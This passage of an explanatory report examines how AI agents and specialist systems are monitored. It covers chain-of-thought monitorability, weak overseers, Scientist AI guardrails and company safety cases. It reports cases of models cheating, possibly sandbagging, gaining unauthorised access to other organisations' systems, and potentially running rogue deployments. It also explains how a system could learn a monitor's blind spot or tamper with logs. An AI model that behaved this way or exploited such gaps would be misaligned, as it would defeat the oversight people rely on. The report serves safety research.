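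METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent group that evaluates AI models, has used this kind of monitoring on GPT-5, a leading model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also drew on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the monitoring results weren't misleading.

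*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seeing an agent's reasoning helped monitors in cases where the agent stated its hidden task there but its use of software tools showed no sign of it. The paper still relies mainly on monitoring actions, since an agent's reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect how it reached its decision.

### Final answers that leave out the reason

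Newer work shows that actions can become less informative while the reasoning stays readable. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their input through the same layers several times, which lets them compute more without writing more. In some tests, the prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer, and a monitor looked for evidence of that influence.

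Monitors that read only the final answer did much worse than those that read the reasoning. On some tasks, they also lost more accuracy as the number of loops increased. Examples from a model with 1.4 billion parameters suggest a possible reason. With more loops, its final answers became shorter and stopped mentioning the cue, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning before the answer still made the connection explicit. These are selected examples from a very small model, so they don't show how common this is in leading models.

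### What the reasoning has to contain

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls a chain of thought monitorable if a monitor can use it to determine whether the model is taking dangerous actions. Whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the chain of thought must include the incriminating part in a form the monitor can read. The paper measures monitorability for human readers, which gives a lower bound on monitorability because an advanced AI might understand text that a person can't.

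Monitorability differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. An agent could give a slightly false account of how it found a shortcut and still reveal that it took one. An agent could also write a safe plan and then do something harmful, which a monitor that read only the plan would miss.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares a monitor that reads the written reasoning with one that also has access to the model's internal activity. Let *X* be the task, *T* the written reasoning, *H* the internal activity, and *Y* whether the agent cheats. The best accuracy each monitor could achieve is

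*A*(text) = average of max P(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

*A*(full) = average of max P(*Y* | *X*, *T*, *H*)

The maximum is over the two possible values of *Y*, because an ideal monitor always picks the more likely one. The second accuracy is never lower than the first. The difference depends on how much information about cheating *H* contains beyond that in *X* and *T*.

Suppose an agent cheats on 20% of its tasks, says so in its reasoning three-quarters of the time, and never says so when it is honest. Suppose also that its activations would reveal every case, and that the task description gives no clue. The best possible monitors would then have these results:

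| What the monitor can read | Cheating caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0% | 80% |
| Task and written reasoning | 75% | 95% |
| Task, written reasoning and internal activity | 100% | 100% |

A real monitor may fall well short of these limits, since extra information is useless to a monitor that can't interpret it.

METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work, and agreed that the risk was low. But it argued that the model could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it did not write down and that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

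Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. If training rewards an agent for reasoning that graders like, the text may come to reflect the graders' preferences more than the agent's plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, calls monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among the notable items in Anthropic's August 2026 report that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure.

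### Specialists that write no reasoning

A drone controller sends commands to motors, and a scan reader marks an image as positive or negative. Neither produces text in which a plan could appear. In the formula, *T* is therefore empty, and any evidence about why the system acted is in *H*. Probes such as SAFE can use some of that evidence, but engineers have to train them on the robot policy's own activations. A general language model can't read a list of activations the way it reads an agent's notes.

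A general overseer of such a specialist is therefore like the monitor that sees only actions, which was the weaker arrangement in the coding study. The overseer also sees the camera image or the scan, but it has to rely on knowledge of the world, as with the truck carrying traffic lights, because it has no written reasoning in which the specialist might admit to a problem.

Engineers could train a specialist to write explanations, but these may be poor evidence of how it makes decisions. Waymo's EMMA, for example, wrote a rationale, but its choice of path didn't seem to depend on it. A coding agent working through a long problem may have to write down some of its steps because it can't keep them all in its internal activity, and that need makes the text informative. A driving system that must respond in a fraction of a second has no similar need.

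### Giving a weak monitor better evidence

A monitor less skilled than the agent can still benefit from better tools. *Back to Basics* (2026) gave six weak monitors hints from conventional security software. Some hints showed where each of the agent's commands came from, which helped the monitors connect steps that looked harmless separately. Others came from scanners that flag security-sensitive actions. With these hints, the monitors separated attacks from normal work better than monitors that saw only the actions, and they caught more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the hints took little extra computation.

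This approach should suit physical specialists too, because it doesn't depend on written reasoning. Ordinary software could give a general overseer the distance to each obstacle, a current list of closed ramps, or the number of liberties each Go group has left. The overseer would then interpret these facts instead of working them out itself and possibly getting them wrong.

Long records are still hard for strong general models to analyse. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so better reading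 alone would not have been enough to find them.

### The case for pairing a narrow system with a weak generalist

AI control means keeping an AI system safe to use even if it is working against its overseers. This is already a practical concern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

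Those agents are powerful generalists. A company could instead give demanding work to a narrow specialist and have a less capable generalist oversee it. The specialist would have little knowledge of the world outside its task. The overseer would have that knowledge but be much less skilled than the specialist. Ideally, neither could do much harm alone.

The first argument for this arrangement is that planning against an overseer takes knowledge. A system has to represent that it is being watched, predict what the overseer will notice, and choose its actions accordingly. KataGo has learned a great deal about Go but nothing about the people who run it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers might operate narrow agents safely if the agents' capabilities are limited enough. They would also restrict each agent to actions within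 its own field, such as driving a car or running laboratory equipment.

The second argument is that a weaker overseer is easier to vet for hidden abilities, because it has few to hide. If a weak model fails every test of long-term planning, it probably can't plan, whereas a very capable model might be failing on purpose. Similarly, the first claim in the safety argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

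### Specialists with general knowledge

Many specialist systems aren't narrow in the relevant sense. For example, the robot policy π0.5 and Waymo's driving system both draw on general models. Bengio and colleagues themselves list distillation from a generalist as a way to make a narrow system. A system made this way may do only one job but still retain a lot of knowledge about people, cameras and rules.

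The harmful plan could also come from a person who tampers with the specialist's training data to make it fail in a particular situation. The specialist would not need to understand why. Bengio and colleagues add that several narrow systems might collude.

Developers can test for the knowledge instead of assuming it is absent. They could check whether a policy's behaviour changes when a monitor is present, or use a specialist trained only on data from its own task. Training only on task data works for Go, where a program can learn from self-play, but a robot trained this way would lack the general model that lets it understand new instructions. Preventing tampering requires ordinary security around training data, whether or not the finished system is narrow.

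### Moving the risk to the overseer

An overseer with broad knowledge and the authority to stop a car or a factory has more of the traits that make AI dangerous than the specialist it oversees. If the main worry is a general system that pursues its own goals, adding a general overseer may make matters worse.

How much risk an overseer adds depends on what it can do. If it can only choose between "continue" and "hand over to the simple controller", engineers can make both options reasonably safe in advance. The boat's general model was similarly restricted to paths that software had already checked.

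Once the overseer's outputs are restricted, the one serious danger left is that it fails to raise an alarm when it should. A weak model is less likely to do this on purpose, but it may do so because it doesn't recognize the problem. Making the overseer less capable therefore makes it easier to trust but also makes it miss problems more often. The best choice is presumably the weakest model that still catches the failures in question, which developers can find only by testing several models.

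### Harm that only an expert can see

The more specialised the task, the more likely it is that a general model will be unable to tell a harmful output from a harmless one. It may recognise that a robot is about to put a metal pan in a microwave, but may not recognise that a molecule proposed by a drug-design program is toxic, or that a change to an encryption program weakens it.

Sometimes the overseer can check a consequence instead of the output. A laboratory can test the molecule on cells, and security software can scan the code, as in *Back to Basics*. Hospitals already have a radiologist's report to compare with each result from a haemorrhage detector. In such cases, the general model has to notice a discrepancy and find out what it means, which takes less expertise than judging the output directly.

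Some tasks have no quick test, and the harm appears only much later. A general overseer can offer very little protection on these tasks, and people could even check less carefully because it hasn't flagged anything. An organisation would have to pay experts to review a sample of the outputs, or not use the specialist for that task.

### Accidents and deliberate failures

The detection rates in the earlier cases come mostly from accidents, so they can be a very poor guide to how well a monitor performs when a system looks for its weak point. Suppose accidental failures come in 20 equally common kinds, and a monitor catches 95% of them because it always catches 19 kinds and never catches the last. If a system has learned which kind goes unnoticed, the monitor will catch none of its deliberate failures, because they will all be of that kind.

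An attacker that played Go at a novice level beat KataGo. It found a weakness through practice, without understanding KataGo's design, so a narrow system can still learn to exploit another one.

That attacker could practise against a frozen copy of its opponent, but an operator can stop a specialist from practising against its monitor. The most obvious precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the specialist's training, because a system that loses reward whenever an alarm sounds may learn to avoid alarms rather than failures. Without practice, a system has to experiment while the monitor is watching. If the monitor catches 40% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row go unnoticed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. This calculation no longer applies once the system finds a kind of failure that the monitor always misses, because it can then repeat that failure.

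Current agents don't seem to be good at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. He warns that these records help only if the agent can't interfere with them, so the systems that store and display them need the same protection as other critical security software. The records are easier to protect from a physical specialist such as a scan reader, which has no reason to have access to its own logs, than from a coding agent, which may need broad access to the computers it works on.

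### Scientist AI

Deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of overseer, called "Scientist AI", which would have very broad knowledge but no goals of its own. They describe agency as depending on intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. The arrangement in the previous sections restricts the specialist's intelligence. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but would only answer questions with probabilities, and would keep no memory between questions.

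It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. If *θ* is a theory and *L* is its length in bits, its weight is

P(*θ* | data) ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | *θ*)

Short theories that fit the data well therefore count most. To predict whether an action will cause harm, the system averages over all the theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(*θ* | data) × P(harm | action, *θ*)

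Suppose a driving system plans to pass a police car that is weaving across a freeway. The guardrail gives a weight of 0.7 to the theory that the officer is avoiding debris, in which case passing has a 2% chance of causing harm. It gives a weight of 0.3 to the theory that the officer is holding back traffic, in which case the chance is 90%. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 28%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 2% and might let the car pass. Many of the monitors in the earlier cases similarly gave a single verdict, without indicating how close the decision was.

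As a guardrail, Scientist AI would take three steps:

1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are often ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule on at least one of those interpretations.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, it rejects the action.

Bengio and colleagues include self-driving and medical systems among those it could check. After a rejection, a simpler system with guaranteed limits might take over, much as in the Simplex architecture.

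They would start by adapting existing language models, which they describe as imperfect. They would later train a replacement from scratch, because a model that imitates human writing might also pick up human-like goals. The replacement would separate the fact that someone wrote a sentence from whether it is true, and would look for the causes of the writing, such as the writer's intentions.

### Whether a system without goals stays that way

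The paper is a research plan, and its replies to objections are arguments rather than test results. Some of the objections go back to much older discussions of "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions.

An oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the bank to fail. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, even an honest oracle would determine the outcome by which one it gave. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask the oracle what would happen if nobody received its answer. But that premise may contradict what the oracle has learned about the world, and probabilities conditional on something impossible are undefined. They would reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, and use a second copy of the oracle to judge whether releasing an answer could do harm.

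Another objection, which they trace to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that a theory could fit the data well and also contain a hidden goal. They reply that the goal would make the theory longer. Ten extra bits reduce its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more bits. Pursuing the plan would also use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

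This reply is persuasive only if the extra bits do nothing to explain the data. A theory that is ten bits longer ends up just as probable as the shorter one if it makes the data 1,024 times as probable. Scientist AI has to model people and other agents to predict what they will do, so its theories will contain many goals. It is hard to ensure that a goal the system describes never starts to guide its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that this threat needs more research.

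Researchers have so far tried the proposed training methods only on theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than leading models. Exact averages over all theories are impossible to compute, so a neural network would have to approximate them. When the network's estimate is uncertain, Bengio and colleagues would use a more cautious threshold. That would reject more harmless actions, and false alarms already outnumber true ones when the specialist rarely fails. Bengio and colleagues also suggest giving the system extra time to reason about difficult questions, which would suit a drug-design program much better than a self-driving car.

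Finally, Scientist AI would need good information about the specialist's situation. If a camera doesn't show the officer, or only a radiologist could recognise a faint bleed, honest probabilities won't supply the missing evidence, though they might at least make the uncertainty visible. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the guardrail would guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

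### How far AI companies rely on monitoring

Monitoring is only one layer of Anthropic's safety case for its own models. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have dangerous hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) is very unlikely to be both widespread and unknown. It then turns to limiting the damage, and judges that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is "likely" to be mitigated, but that harm from unknown, widespread misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be. It distinguishes monitoring that examines records afterwards from measures that block actions, such as restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes.

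In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

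The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged the risk from a previous model to be very low but not negligible, and warned that similar behaviour might have gone undetected.

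This conclusion gives some support to the case for weak overseers, since most of the reassurance currently comes from models' limited capability. Safety has therefore not yet depended much on monitoring. As models improve, that reassurance will shrink, and monitoring will have to become much more reliable to compensate.

In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. The scan had missed it because an AI agent searching for relevant transcripts overlooked a whole set of them, not because a model misjudged the evidence.

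Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This result is reassuring about incidents that leave clear traces, but it is weaker evidence about subtle ones because Claude came from the same family as the models under review and may have shared some of their errors.

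Monitoring can also work much faster than this. In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so most of the delay came after the alarm, while people decided what to do. A faster model would not have shortened that part of the delay, which would be too long for a car or a drone. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot exercise by METR has since found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring.
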